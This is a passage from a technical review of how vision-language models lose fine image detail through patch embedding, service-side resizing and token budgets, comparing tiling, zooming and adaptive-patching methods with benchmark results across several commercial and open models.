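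| ViLT | Patches | 15 | 71.3 | 76.1 |

ViLT was more than 40 times as fast as VinVL but scored 4.7 points lower on VQA and 7 points lower on NLVR2. UNITER scored slightly higher than ViLT on VQA and slightly lower on NLVR2. ViLT trailed VinVL by more in image retrieval. Given a caption from COCO, ViLT ranked the right photograph first 42.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for VinVL.

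These differences don't isolate the effect of patches, because the region-based models received images of up to 800 × 1,333 pixels, about four times as many pixels as ViLT received. ViLT would shrink the street photograph from the first section to 512 × 384. The number plate would be 20 pixels wide and less than 5 high, small enough to fit in a single patch, and its last digit would be about 2 × 3 pixels.

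Kim and colleagues suspect that a detector's separate object vectors also make VQA easier to learn, because VQA questions are usually about objects. They needed a replacement for the training task of predicting a hidden region's class. They tried having the model predict the average colour of a hidden patch, but NLVR2 accuracy fell from 74.6 to 73.5. An average colour contains no information about shape, so this task probably did little to make the model preserve detail.

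The accuracy figures also can't confirm the argument about vocabulary, because NLVR2 and COCO, like VQA, mostly contain everyday objects that detectors already knew.

### What the projection must discard

The shape of E determines how much it is forced to lose. If a patch has no more numbers than the output vector, E can give every possible patch a different vector, and one could recover the pixels by solving a set of linear equations. If the patch has more numbers than the vector, it can change in at least 3P² − D independent directions with no effect on the vector:

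$$\dim \ker E \;\ge\; 3P^2 - D .$$

*Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) states the same condition for a many-to-one embedding.

| Example | Patch side P | Numbers per patch | Width D | Minimum number of lost directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder with 336-pixel input | 14 | 588 | 1,024 | 0 |
| ViT, base size | 16 | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| ViLT | 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |

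A 2 × 2 patch of grey pixels illustrates a lost direction. Suppose the projection keeps only the average brightness and the difference between the left and right halves. A dark line down the left side then gives a different vector from one down the right, but a dark line along the top gives the same vector as one along the bottom, so no later layer can distinguish those two. If the projection also kept the differences between top and bottom and between the two diagonals, the vector would determine all four pixels exactly.

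ViLT's projection must discard three quarters of the directions in which a patch can vary, but it can still register a change to a single pixel. Changing the red value of one pixel by δ changes the vector by δ times one column of E, which has an effect unless all 768 weights in that column are zero. However, some different combinations of pixel changes produce the same vector. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so 768 numbers can still describe most of the variation in ordinary patches, and the projection probably loses mainly fine texture.

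A zero in the last column means only that the shape of the matrix doesn't force any loss. Training may still produce a matrix that shrinks some differences almost to nothing, and rounding can then erase them. An auditor needs the trained weights to find out whether this has happened.

### Are details smaller than a patch lost?

Patch embedding can preserve details smaller than a patch, even though it turns each patch into a single vector. A 16-pixel patch projected to 768 numbers can keep every pixel, and so can a 14-pixel patch projected to 1,024. Even where the projection must lose something, as in ViLT, the loss depends on which patterns the matrix merges, so it can still preserve small patterns.

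The idea may still be roughly right in practice if trained models can't recognise anything smaller than a patch. *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) introduces FineSightBench, a benchmark that measures how small a target can be before models stop recognising it. The targets are 4 to 48 pixels in size, on canvases of 448 × 448. Some tasks test whether the model can recognise letters, shapes or objects, and others test whether it can count small targets, put them in order or work out how they are arranged.

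Recognition improves with target size and levels off at around 12 pixels. Li and colleagues list patch sizes of 12 to 16 pixels for several current models, so recognition is near its best for targets no larger than one patch. In Qwen3-VL, if the canvas is not resized, a 12-pixel target covers 56 per cent of the area of a patch and 14 per cent of that of a visual token. This suggests that models don't lose everything smaller than a patch. If they did, recognition with 16-pixel patches should stay at chance until targets exceeded 16 pixels.

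The twelve-pixel threshold is not universal, because it summarises results for several models and kinds of target, and a service that enlarges the canvas gives its encoder more pixels. Shi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring targets in tokens after resizing, and Gemini 4 needed 0.29 tokens per side, which is also well below the size of one token.

Models remain weak at counting and ordering in FineSightBench even with larger targets. A 48-pixel target is three 16-pixel patches wide, so patch size is unlikely to be the main reason. The models may receive enough information about each target but fail to combine it. Their answers alone cannot confirm this, because a model could recognise one target without having received information about every target and its position.

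Probing experiments suggest that later stages lose more fine detail than the projection does. *ResVision* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen 3.8 and found that they recovered fine structure less well from the final visual tokens than from the patch vectors. This fits the algebra, although a linear probe can also fail because the encoder has stored the information in a more complicated form.

An earlier experiment also points to the encoder. In *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs to report the colour values of individual pixels. The models did this poorly when only the connector and language model were trained, and much better when the vision encoder was trained too. Training the encoder changes its weights but not its patch size, so patch size could not have caused the poor predictions.

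### Smaller patches, down to one pixel

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws in Patchification* that making patches smaller helps considerably, even if patches don't have to lose detail. They trained vision models, with no language model attached, on patches from 16 pixels across down to a single pixel, keeping the image size and training recipe the same.

The experiments used two architectures, DeiT and Adventurer. DeiT is a version of ViT. Its attention layers compare every pair of vectors, so the computation they require grows with the square of the number of patches. Adventurer is based on a design called Mamba, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. Only Adventurer required little enough computation to train on 224 × 224 images with one vector per pixel, or 50,176 vectors per image.

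The table gives the base-sized Adventurer's accuracy on ImageNet, where the task is to choose one of 1,000 labels for a photograph. Training times are in hours, for one pass through the training images on one A100 graphics processor.

| Patch side | Vectors per image | Adventurer accuracy (%) | Adventurer hours | DeiT hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9 | 1.76 | 1.86 |
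| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3 | 6.86 | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5 | 27.45 | 80.06 |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6 | 115.08 | 967.99 |

Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches produced about two thirds of the total gain and took four times as long. The last reduction in patch size also quadrupled the time but added only 0.1 points, which could easily be random variation between training runs. DeiT's usual recipe requires 300 passes over the training data, so training it on single pixels would take about 290,000 hours. It would also need about 16 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 62 megabytes for 16-pixel patches.

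Smaller patches also improved results on tasks that depend on location. In object detection on COCO, the base-sized Adventurer's average precision rose from 44.1 with 64-pixel patches to 48.4 with 16-pixel patches and 50.3 with 4-pixel patches. On ADE20k, a test in which the model labels every pixel, its score without a decoder, the extra network that usually refines the labels, rose from 44.0 with 16-pixel patches to 46.8 with 2-pixel patches. With a decoder and 16-pixel patches, it scored 45.7.

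Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller patches preserve information that larger ones lose through compression. As a control, they kept the 16-pixel patches and lengthened the sequence by interpolating between the vectors. With DeiT on 128-pixel images, interpolating from 64 to 1,024 vectors raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.2%. Reaching the same length with smaller patches raised it to 82.3%, so a longer sequence alone explains very little of the gain.

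However, the control doesn't show that the information was missing from the larger patches. A 64 × 64 image contains 12,288 colour values. Cutting it into sixteen 16-pixel patches gives DeiT sixteen vectors of 768 numbers, also 12,288 in total. The projection could therefore preserve the whole image, yet the study's accuracy at this image size was 68.2 per cent with 16-pixel patches, compared with 81.3 per cent when every pixel had its own vector.

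Some of this difference may be real loss of information, if training produced a matrix that discards certain directions. But much of it is probably a difference in what Xu and colleagues call usable information. With one vector per pixel, attention layers can compare any two points in the image directly. With 16-pixel patches, the model must first extract the relevant pixels from a vector that describes all 256 pixels in the patch. Interpolated vectors blend neighbouring patches, so they don't make this extraction easier.

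Keeping more of a photograph's original pixels helps more than cutting the image into smaller patches. Adventurer scored 0.4 points higher with 448-pixel images and 16-pixel patches than with 224-pixel images and 8-pixel patches. Both settings produce 784 vectors, but the larger image contains four times as many pixels. ImageNet photographs average about 490 × 430 pixels, and enlarging them beyond their original size brought no gain.

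### Where the grid cuts

The grid also falls in arbitrary places relative to the objects. In the resized street photograph, the last digit of the plate measures about 7 × 11 pixels and would easily fit inside a 16-pixel patch. Whether it does depends on where it happens to lie. If a target of w × h pixels, no larger than the patch, can start at any pixel with equal probability, the chance that it falls entirely inside one patch is

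$$\frac{(P-w+1)(P-h+1)}{P^2}.$$

The digit has a (10 × 6)/256, or 23 per cent, chance of falling inside a single patch. Otherwise, the grid splits it between two or four patches. A 12-pixel square from FineSightBench would fall inside a single patch only about 10 per cent of the time. Most targets smaller than a patch therefore reach the encoder in pieces, each mixed with some of the background.

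Moving the photograph by 16 pixels shifts the patch contents to new positions but leaves them unchanged, except at the edges. Moving it by three pixels changes the contents of nearly every patch that isn't uniform. The encoder has to learn that the resulting vectors describe the same scene. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) notes that performance can therefore vary with where patch boundaries fall, even when the image contains the same information.

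Large objects have the opposite problem. A car may cover hundreds of patches, some of which also contain road or another car, and no vector is reserved for the car as a whole. Attention can combine the pieces, and evidently often does, since patch-based VLMs describe cars well. But splitting objects across patches makes it harder to track which pieces belong together when many similar objects are close to one another.

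A target's position relative to the patch boundaries is therefore a separate variable in an audit. A 16-pixel grid has 256 possible alignments, and ten photographs with the digit in the same alignment cover only one of them.

### Choosing the patch size for each image

Several groups have tried to adapt the patches to the image. In *One Patch Doesn't Fit All*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe AdaPatch, a method that chooses one patch size for each image. They first converted Qwen2.5-VL, which normally uses 14-pixel patches, to patch sizes from 7 to 42 pixels and tested it on images of different resolutions. Smaller patches worked better at low resolution and larger ones at high resolution. At the same resolution, documents needed smaller patches than charts, which needed smaller patches than general photographs.

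AdaPatch first estimates how much detail an image would lose by shrinking. It computes features from the image and from a half-size copy cut into patches half as wide, so that both have the same number of patches. The information density ρ is one minus the average cosine similarity between matching features. With the default settings, and leaving aside rounding and limits, the patch size for an image whose shorter side is r pixels is

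$$s^* = 14\left(\frac{r}{896}\right)^{0.5}\left(\frac{0.2}{\rho}\right)^{0.3}.$$

A small, dense document (r = 448, ρ = 0.4) gets 8-pixel patches, while a large, sparse photograph (r = 1,792, ρ = 0.1) gets 24-pixel patches.

The model also needs a matrix E for each new patch size. In the training-free version, Liu and colleagues calculate it from the original matrix so that resizing an image and its patches by the same factor leaves the vectors nearly unchanged. Using 7-pixel patches is then much like doubling the image's size by interpolation and cutting it into 14-pixel patches, and using 28-pixel patches is much like halving the image's size first. A 28-pixel patch has 2,352 values, but its vector depends on at most 588 independent combinations of them, because the converted matrix is calculated from one with 588 inputs.

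Across four models and 16 benchmarks, 58 of the 64 results improved and six fell. The largest gains were on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images that range from 56 × 56 to 1,344 × 1,344 pixels. On its 1,000-point scale, Ovis2.5-2B rose from 706 to 814, SAIL-VL-2B from 783 to 855 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 821 to 845. Ovis2.5-2B fell from 93.9 to 93.2 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents.

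Liu and colleagues attribute the original models' weakness mainly to their fixed patch size. But the training-free conversion closely resembles resizing, so the results may equally show that each encoder works best when text and objects are the same size as in its training data.

### Smaller patches where there is more detail

AdaPatch still cuts the whole image into equal squares. Chickering, Li and Chen (2026), in *QLIP*, let the size vary within an image. Their method divides the image into quarters, then divides each quarter again, and stops when a square contains little change or reaches the encoder's patch size of 14 pixels. For a square I, the stopping rule is

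$$\max_{x,y}\,(\partial_x I + \partial_y I) < \alpha,$$

where the derivatives measure how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel and α is a chosen threshold. Squares larger than 14 pixels then shrink to that size. If only one quarter of a 4 × 4 grid contains detail, the method produces seven patches instead of 16, three for the plain quarters and four for the detailed one.

Chickering and colleagues applied QLIP to LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM from 2023 whose CLIP encoder normally takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. They trained a small network to supply position vectors for the irregular patches and left the encoder and language model unchanged. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution photographs, accuracy rose from 45.0 to 58.6 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 42.4 to 53.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

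The smaller model got worse at some other tasks, falling from 62.5 to 59.7 on the general benchmark MM-Bench and from 49.0 to 47.3 on RealWorldQA. The reported scores are the best from a search over thresholds and image sizes, so they probably overstate what a user would get with settings chosen in advance. This way of dividing images, called a quadtree, accounts for only part of the gain on V*. The model already made better use of large images with the new position network and no merging of patches.

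A quadtree can also lose detail in a new way. Faint grey writing on a white wall may not change brightness sharply enough to exceed the threshold. A square of 56 × 56 pixels containing the writing would then shrink to 14 × 14, leaving one sixteenth of its pixels. An audit that uses only high-contrast targets would not detect this loss.

### Adding objects to the grid

*A Spitting Image* (2024) replaced square patches with superpixels, irregular groups of neighbouring pixels that follow the edges in an image. In *ObjecTok*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the square patches and added one token for each object. They outlined the objects with a segmentation network that isn't restricted to a fixed list of classes, then used a separate encoder to turn each object into a vector. They trained this encoder to match the object's appearance and name, reconstruct hidden parts of its outline and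 predict its position. The language model also receives a vector that encodes how confident the segmentation network was.

The resulting model uses the same CLIP encoder and started from the same language model as the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.3 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are present. LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.0. But the two models learned from different instruction data, and Wang, Liu and colleagues report no version trained on the new data with patches alone, so the object tokens may explain only part of the improvement.

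A version trained without patch tokens scored 108 instead of 178 on the MME benchmark's counting questions, and 88 instead of 170 on its colour questions, each out of 200. Oat-VLA, the robot model in the previous section, worked without a full grid of patches, but in much simpler scenes. For questions about whole photographs, even an object encoder without a fixed vocabulary left out much of what the patches supplied.

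## Image resizing and token budgets

Patch embedding starts from the resized image, and the amount of detail left in that image depends on the service. Vendors limit each image in pixels, tokens or both, and their services shrink or reject images that exceed the limits. These rules vary by vendor, model and setting, so the same photograph can reach two models at very different sizes.

### What each service does to an image

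Anthropic's *Vision*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives limits for an image's long side and its token count, with each token covering 28 × 28 pixels. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for all other Claude models. The service shrinks a larger image to the largest size that meets both limits and keeps its proportions. It rejects images with a side longer than 8,000 pixels.

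Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit usually decides the final size. A scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels is within the older models' pixel limit, but it would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1,307. Claude reports positions in the smaller image's coordinates. For example, an older Claude model receives a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot at 1,456 × 819. If it correctly places a button at the right-hand edge, an auditor who forgets to convert the coordinates will find the answer 464 pixels off and may blame the model's perception.

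OpenAI measures images in patches of 32 × 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives images at full size, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting instead shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. Among older models, the default limit is 10,000 patches for GPT-5.5 and 2,500 for GPT-5.4. The setting names can be misleading, because "low" allows GPT-5.4 up to 6,144 patches, more than "high" does. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* warns that small fields on a form, such as email addresses, tend to degrade first when an image shrinks.

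Google's *Media resolution* lists four levels for Gemini 3 and 4, with at most 280, 560, 1,120 and 2,240 tokens per image. The default is 1,120. Google does not say how many pixels a token covers.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports a limit of 16,384 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, far above the 2,500 that Shi and colleagues used for Qwen3-VL. Vohra and Xu also checked all four vendors' rules against the token counts that the services reported for their test images. Every count matched once they accounted for the prompt text.

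An option called "original" doesn't guarantee that the model receives the original pixels. DeepSeek's *Vision* says this option keeps the original image, but also says the service resizes every image before the model processes it.

The table applies the rules to two targets, each with a side of m = 20 pixels in the original file. One is the last digit of the number plate in the 4,096 × 3,072 street photograph, and the other is a car in an 8,000 × 6,000 drone photograph. The values are tokens per target side, S.

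| Model and setting | Digit in street photograph | Car in drone photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Older Claude models | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 0.63 | Rejected |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, highest level | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 0.37 |

### Fixed, tiled and native resolution

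Systems with fixed resolution, such as LLaVA-1.5, produce about the same number of tokens for every image. Gemini comes close to this design. Vohra and Xu found that, at the default level, any 4:3 image becomes 38 × 28 tokens, whatever its size. Shi and colleagues instead say that the service adds blank padding to fit the image to a square grid. The two accounts agree for square images, but their values of S differ by about an eighth for a 4:3 photograph.

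Tiling cuts the image into pieces and gives each piece its own tokens. This can preserve more detail than a single fixed-size image, but a service may shrink the image before cutting it. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI first fits the image into a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel square, then reduces its shorter side to 768 pixels, and then counts tiles of 512 × 512. The street photograph shrinks to 1,024 × 768 and takes up four tiles, and the digit is then 4 pixels wide and 6 high. The drone photograph shrinks to the same size, which leaves the car less than 3 pixels wide.

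Native resolution keeps the image at its original size and lets the number of tokens grow. GPT-6 Astra at its default setting and Qwen3.8-27B both do this up to their limits, and the street photograph takes 12,288 patches in either. Above the limit, Qwen's software shrinks the image and OpenAI's service returns an error. The caller notices the error but may not notice the automatic shrinking.

### Two worked cases

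At full size, the drone photograph would need 286 × 215 = 61,490 of Claude's tokens. The largest permitted size with the same proportions is 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, which takes 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens. One more pixel of width would start another column of tokens and exceed the limit. The scale is therefore s = 2,212/8,000 ≈ 0.277, the car shrinks to about 5.5 pixels, and

$$S = \frac{ms}{t} = \frac{20 \times 0.277}{28} \approx 0.20.$$

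The car covers about 4 per cent of one token's area. A crop at the original resolution would raise S to 20/28 ≈ 0.71, but the car would still span less than one token per side.

The second case is an architectural drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels from Shi and colleagues. Its symbols are 74 pixels across, large enough for a person to recognise easily. With a budget of 2,500 tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, the drawing shrinks to about 17 per cent of its original width. The symbols become about 13 pixels across, which gives S ≈ 0.40.

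A larger budget helps less than one might expect. An image of W × H pixels, shrunk by the factor s, has s²WH pixels. N tokens of side t can cover at most Nt² pixels, so

$$s^2WH \le Nt^2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad S = \frac{ms}{t} \le m\sqrt{\frac{N}{WH}}.$$

Doubling N multiplies the right-hand side by √2, so S rises by at most 41 per cent. For the drawing, that means an increase from 0.40 to 0.56. To reach S = 1.5 over the whole drawing takes at least

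$$\frac{WH}{m^2}S^2 \approx 35{,}500$$

tokens, 14 times the budget. The same calculation for the car gives 270,000 tokens. If an image already fits within the limits, a larger budget changes nothing. A 1,000 × 1,000 photograph takes 1,296 tokens in every Claude model.

The token side t cancels out of the bound. A service with larger tokens keeps more pixels for the same token budget, but this does not increase the number of tokens each target spans.

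### Too few tokens, or too much to search

To measure how much S matters, Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. Each request contained an image and one example of the target, such as a symbol from a drawing's legend. The model had to return the centre of every instance, and a point counted as correct if it lay within half a target's width of the true centre. The 3,398 images included architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and artificial scenes.

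They argue that a model may miss an object because the object spans too few tokens or because a single request gives the model too much to search through and report. They call the amount to search through and report L, referred to here as the search load.

Gemini 3.8 allows a fairly direct test of S because the caller can change the number of tokens without changing the image file. In artificial scenes with 8-pixel targets, it found 44 per cent of the targets at the lowest of three token budgets, 54 per cent at the middle one and 71 per cent at the highest. The S at which models found half the targets varied greatly, from below 0.3 for some to 1.28 for the weakest.

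To test the effect of search load, Shi and colleagues added targets while keeping the image size, the number of tokens and S constant. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22 per cent when there were 96. In another test, they packed eight pieces of a drawing into one image for GPT-5.6 without changing the scale. The share of symbols it found fell from 77 to 47 per cent, although half of these requests contained four targets or fewer. The failed answers in these tests ended normally, so a limit on answer length doesn't explain the failures.

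Both limits have eased in newer models. The threshold S fell from 0.76 in Gemini 3.8 to 0.29 in Gemini 4. The minimum number of tokens needed to cover an image grows with S², so it fell to about a seventh. In a set of 34 drawings, the whole image already gave Gemini 3.8 enough tokens per target for 19 of them, and Gemini 4 for 32. Newer models also handle a larger search load. GPT-5.4 found 85 per cent of 96 targets and GPT-5.6 found 99 per cent, while GPT-6.1 showed no decline with 324 targets. These targets were well separated and in artificial scenes, and drawings remained harder.

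### When splitting an image is safe

A caller can raise S and reduce the search load by cutting the image into several views and sending each separately. Shi and colleagues prove that this can't lower the expected share of targets found if every view shows the targets at least as large as the whole image would and neighbouring views overlap by the width of one target.

The proof assumes that, on average, the model's detections do not fall when the same content gets more tokens or when some of the content is removed at the same scale. Because the views overlap, each target appears whole in at least one of them. Cutting out that view removes other content, and enlarging it gives the target more tokens, so neither step reduces expected detections. Adding up the targets over all the views gives the result. The result covers only targets that the model finds, and a split can still add false detections.

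Both conditions on the views are necessary. If every border between views cuts through a target, or if only a shrunken view contains it whole, a model can satisfy both assumptions and still miss the target. In the study's data, splitting images into quarters with no overlap cuts through 9 to 19 per cent of the targets. A common method rescales every image until its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then tiles it. This helps with the large drawing, but in a drawing of 2,489 × 1,301 pixels it lowered S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4 found three quarters of the symbols instead of all of them.

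In a controlled test on eight models, the theory predicted which of two requests should find more targets in each of 40 comparisons. The predicted request found significantly more in 24 comparisons and significantly fewer in none. In other experiments, four of 89 comparisons violated the prediction, all with OpenAI models that received larger images than usual. In the most striking case, GPT-5.6's F1 score on 14 drawings fell from 0.89 to 0.33 when it received far more pixels. Roboflow's company blog post *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* reports that OpenAI confirmed less stable behaviour on images of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels or more. Auditors therefore can't assume that the highest resolution is the fairest test.

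Shi and colleagues then applied a rule of giving each target at least 1.5 tokens per side and never zooming out. The table shows the share of targets each model found.

| Model | Drawings, whole | Drawings, split | Floor plans, whole | Floor plans, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
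| Gemini 4 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The gains were statistically significant in five of the ten comparisons: both for Gemini 3.8, both for Qwen3-VL, and the one on drawings for Gemini 4. The rule used 3 to 9 times as many tokens as the whole image did. Resolution alone does not explain all the misses on the floor plans. GPT-6.1 still missed 39 per cent of the symbols at 1.5 or more tokens per side. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL found more of these symbols in smaller views, so the amount of image to search probably accounts for some of the remaining misses.

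Some systems choose where to zoom. GPT-5.6 with a zoom tool reached an F1 of 0.97 on full drawings, compared with 0.91 for fixed tiles. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL scored poorly with such a tool, although they counted the symbols as accurately as they did with tiles. They often failed to convert positions in a crop into positions in the whole drawing, so a score based on location understated what they could perceive.

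### An eye exam for seven models

Vohra and Xu measured how small a printed letter can be before a model fails to read it. Each image showed a random code of five characters on a white label, with a red ring around the label so that the model didn't have to search for it. The capital letters were 4 to 128 pixels high. The background was plain grey and came in four sizes, from 1,024 × 768 to 8,000 × 6,000 pixels. FineSightBench, by contrast, uses canvases too small for any of these services to shrink. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original file, at which a model read half the codes without error.

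| Model and setting | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limits | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowest level | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
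| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

For Claude, resizing explains most of the pattern. On the largest canvas, the newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones. If only resizing mattered, letters would have to be 1.74 times as large under the older limits. The measured ratio was 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for Haiku, a smaller Claude model. The prediction is less exact on the 4,096-pixel canvas, where the measured ratio was about 1.55 for both models.

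Qwen's result doesn't fit this explanation. Its software leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet the letters had to grow from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The model received every pixel of the label and had its location. The larger number of tokens may have made the label harder to use, but the exam doesn't test this.

Gemini departs from the prediction in the other direction. On the smallest canvas, 3.8 Flash needed letters 0.15 of a token high, but on the largest it could read letters just 0.06 of a token high. A token from a large image evidently carries more detail than one from a small image. Vohra and Xu found that the results fit a simpler rule, in which the service shrinks every large image to a fixed width. They estimate this width at 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the default level, so each token covers a square roughly 60 to 70 pixels wide. If so, Gemini keeps at least as many pixels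 as Claude does while using less than a quarter of the tokens. The estimate may be somewhat high, because it relies on letters close to the smallest size in the exam.

S is therefore a poor basis for comparing Gemini with other vendors' models. Even for Gemini alone, the S that a target needs depends on the size of the image, so the threshold of 0.29 may not apply to much larger photographs. The improvement from Gemini 3.8 to Gemini 4 is still valid, because both models processed the same images on the same token grid.

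The digit on the number plate is 25 pixels high, well above what any of the seven models needed on the 4,096-pixel canvas. All seven would probably read it if it were as sharp as the printed codes and ringed in red. Failures on real photographs must often have causes other than the digit's size, such as blur, an oblique angle or the difficulty of finding the plate.

### What tiles and crops recover

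For a more realistic test, Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They took 191 from V\*Bench, 150 from HR-Bench 8K (a set of very large photographs) and 260 from MME-RealWorld, half about satellite and aerial images and half about surveillance images. Every question had an extra option saying that the image didn't show enough detail, and choosing it counted as wrong.

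The study compared three main ways to send a photograph to the model. The simplest was to send the original file. The second was to send an overview and four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The third was a two-step zoom, in which the model first named the region it needed and then received that region with the overview. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original file | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
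|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for Claude and Gemini, and the two-step zoom did about as well with only 40 per cent of the image tokens. Gemini's highest resolution level added just 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash. The original-file scores for OpenAI's models mostly reflect rejected images. The service refused the photograph for 215 of the 601 questions. Sol answered 79.0 per cent of the rest correctly, but counting refusals as wrong lowered its score to 50.7, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of poor vision.

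Tiles also helped when photographs had not been shrunk. Claude received the photographs for 304 of the questions at full size, and Haiku's accuracy on these rose by 12.2 points with tiles, while Sonnet's rose by 5.3. The service shrank the photographs for the remaining 297 questions, and there Haiku gained 16.8 points and Sonnet gained 17.2. If tiles would have helped both groups equally without shrinking, then shrinking accounts for about 6 of Sonnet's overall gain of 11 points, but only about 2 of Haiku's 14.5. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different photographs.

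A tile from a full-size photograph shows an object at the same scale as before, so S doesn't change, and the model still has the whole scene to search. But the object now appears twice and fills a larger part of one of the images. Vohra and Xu believe that this larger share helps. Either way, the original image already contained the necessary pixels, so these failures occurred after resizing.

### Confident answers about lost details

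The same study shows what models answer when they miss a detail. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong with the original file. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each model also got between 8 and 37 questions right with the original file and wrong with tiles. In about half the cases, Claude and Gemini each chose the option saying that the image didn't show enough detail.

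The vendors differed in how often their models were confidently wrong. Each model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Haiku gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 70 in 9 per cent of all cases and Sonnet in 5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for Flash-Lite and 43 per cent for Flash. Gemini users would often have no warning that the model was guessing about something it hadn't seen.

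In the eye exam, by contrast, Gemini rarely claimed to have read codes that were much too small. Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the difference, because a multiple-choice question always gives the model plausible answers to guess from. An audit of false confidence should therefore use more than one answer format.

Vohra and Xu built a check to tell callers, before they send a photograph, whether it needs tiles. The check combined the service's resizing rule with the results of the eye exam to estimate whether a detail 16 pixels high would still be readable, and recommended tiles or a crop if not. For Claude and Gemini, it approved the original file for at least 96 per cent of the questions, but accuracy with the original files was 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles.

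The check failed because its standard was too lenient. At default settings, the smallest readable letters are at most about 14 pixels high, even in a photograph of 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, so a 16-pixel detail nearly always passed. In the eye exam, however, "readable" means that the model can read clean, clearly marked text half the time. Answering a question about an object in a busy scene is harder. In V\*Bench, the median target measures 36 pixels on its shorter side, and tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

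Shi and colleagues recommend at least 1.5 tokens per side, which would be a stricter standard. For Claude, this is 42 pixels in the image the model receives, and more than half of V\*Bench's targets are already smaller than that on their shorter side before the image is shrunk. Nobody has tested this threshold on the 601 questions. Lowering the size in the original check to 8 pixels recovered about half the benefit of tiles for Claude.

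For Claude, the reply was a better guide to whether tiles were needed. Sending the original file first, and tiles only if the answer was unsure, scored within 1.4 points of always sending tiles and used 62 to 70 per cent of the tokens. With Gemini, the same method scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below always sending tiles, because many of its wrong answers sounded certain.

### Brief events in video

With video, the front end discards whole frames before it resizes the rest. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, and Google warns that this may miss details in rapid motion. If an event lasts d seconds, starts at a random moment, and the service samples r frames per second, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

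$$P(\text{at least one frame}) = \min(1, rd).$$

At one frame per second, a warning light that flashes for 0.2 seconds has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a frame. Seeing a movement usually takes two frames. A movement that lasts 1.5 seconds always appears in at least one frame but has only a 50 per cent chance of appearing in two.

If the flash falls between frames, the visual tokens are exactly the same as for an otherwise identical video without it, and only the soundtrack can reveal the flash. Such exact equality happens routinely with video, but is mostly a limiting case for still images.

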